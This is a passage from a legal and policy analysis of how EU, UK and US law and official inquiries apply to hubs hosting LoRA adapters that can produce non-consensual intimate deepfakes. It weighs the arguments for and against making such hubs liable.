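| Law | Adapter file | Pictures | Uploader | Hub | Downloader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive on violence against women | No | Yes, once public | No | Not directly | Yes, if they make and publish pictures |
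| EU ban on AI systems for intimate deepfakes | Unclear | Through the system or its user | Possibly | Unclear for files, more likely for apps | Yes, if they create such pictures |
| UK offences of making and sharing | No | Yes | No | Not directly | Yes |
| UK ban on supplying tools | Yes | No | Yes | Probably, if it counts as supplying | No |
| US Take It Down Act | No | Yes, once published | No | Must remove pictures on request | Yes, if they publish pictures |

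An EU directive adopted in May 2024 requires member states to make it a crime to produce or alter material so that it appears to show a person in explicit sexual activity and then make it public. It does not require them to punish someone who makes such a picture and keeps it private, or someone who supplies the adapter. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe both this directive and a newer ban under the EU's AI Act.

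The newer ban covers AI systems that are designed to create non-consensual intimate content or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. It also covers AI-generated sexual images of children. The European Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026, and the ban is due to apply from 2 December. When Bouchaud and Semenzin wrote in July, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, still had to adopt it formally.

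It is doubtful whether this ban covers a hub that hosts an adapter. The AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. An image-editing app on Hugging Face has an interface and so fits the term "system" well, but a LoRA on its own is only a component of a model. A regulator might still argue that a LoRA made to undress a particular person in images is part of a prohibited system, or that the hub places such a system on the market when its own generator can run the LoRA.

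The requirement for reasonable safeguards is also hard to apply to a LoRA file. An app developer can filter prompts and pictures, but a safeguard for a LoRA has to be built into the file, as the *LoRAShield* edit is. Whether a regulator would consider such an edit a reasonable safeguard is unknown.

UK law deals more directly with tools for making non-consensual sexual images. In June 2026, Transformer reported that sharing such images is illegal in the UK and the US, and that creating them is illegal in the UK and some American states. Neither country had a ban on distributing the tools in force, but the UK had passed one that was awaiting implementation. That ban could cover the LoRAs Transformer found whose file names mentioned a pornographic base model. It would be harder to apply to an ordinary face adapter, which also has harmless uses.

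The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Websites that host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. A person depicted in an explicit sample image on an adapter's page could use this rule to have the image removed. The adapter would probably stay up, because it is not an image of anyone. In January 2026 the US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. Biometric Update notes that the bill would apply only after the harm has occurred.

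### Official inquiries

Authorities have moved faster against a company that generates the images itself. In February 2026 French prosecutors raided the Paris offices of X after sexual deepfakes and child abuse material appeared on the social network. British regulators opened investigations into Grok, the chatbot X users had used to make such images. Biometric Update also reports that 37 American state attorneys general took action against Grok's developer, xAI, 35 of them through an open letter demanding stronger prevention. These authorities could examine what the company's own servers had produced, whereas a hub has no comparable records of the images its users generate at home.

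Hugging Face's image-editing apps run on servers it provides, and Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to its chief executive about them in July 2026. Besides the questions about filtering and removal described earlier, she asked what review an app went through before it became public and how many apps the company had found capable of making such images. She also asked which duties fell to Hugging Face, the app's operator, the model's developer and any outside provider.

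That last question is the most relevant to adapters, because each of these parties can say another is responsible. The letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee, requests answers but does not require the company to give them. Its question about reporting by depicted people covers models and file collections as well as apps, so it includes LoRAs.

### The case for and against hub liability

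In a footnote, Hassan's letter cites a law article by Bao Kham Chau and George He (2025), who argue that those who control the infrastructure of generative AI should take reasonable steps when they learn of harmful activity. A hub can restrict a file for all users at once, while the police would have to find each person who downloaded it. The hub also gains money or users from popular files. When a LoRA's name includes both an actress and a pornographic base model, a moderator needs little judgment to recognize the problem.

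Hosts reply that they cannot tell what a general-purpose file is for. This argument holds up well for a base model, and fairly well for a general model of adult content, which people can use to draw invented characters. It is much weaker for most adapters, which are made to narrow a model to one concept. The Hangzhou court relied on this when it held that a LoRA's stable output made infringement foreseeable.

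A face adapter falls in between, since a hub can foresee who will appear in the pictures but not what that person will be doing. A downloader might want satire of a president, a birthday card or pornography. Holding the hub liable for every picture would make it responsible for choices it cannot see. Requiring the depicted person's consent would avoid that problem, because the hub would only need to know who is depicted. But it would also remove legitimate satire unless the rule had an exception, and applying that exception would require a moderator to judge purpose.

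How much a hub must know before it is liable also matters. Liability without fault, as in Guangzhou, would give hubs a reason to delete anything that might infringe, including adapters that an illustrator had the right to publish. If liability instead depends on how obvious the infringement is, uploaders can call a file "Test model", as some did after Civitai's ban, and the hub can truthfully say that nothing on the page looked wrong. The Shanghai platform's approach, with some review beforehand and prompt deletion after a complaint, is a workable compromise for copyright owners who have staff to look for copies, but it does little for a private person who never finds the page.

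Proof is another difficulty. Getty also argued that its watermark might appear on pornographic pictures and damage its reputation. The judge rejected this because, apart from some pictures of Miley Cyrus, there was no evidence that anyone had really made such pictures. An actor who sued a hub over what people made at home with a LoRA could face the same objection, since the pictures would usually stay on private computers.

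Hosts would find it hardest to call a duty impractical if it required them to block repeat uploads only after a first valid complaint, because they could block exact copies by hash matching. The Hangzhou order points in this direction, since it required Shuimu to prevent further infringement as well as delete the files. A court would still have to decide how much searching for altered copies it could reasonably expect.
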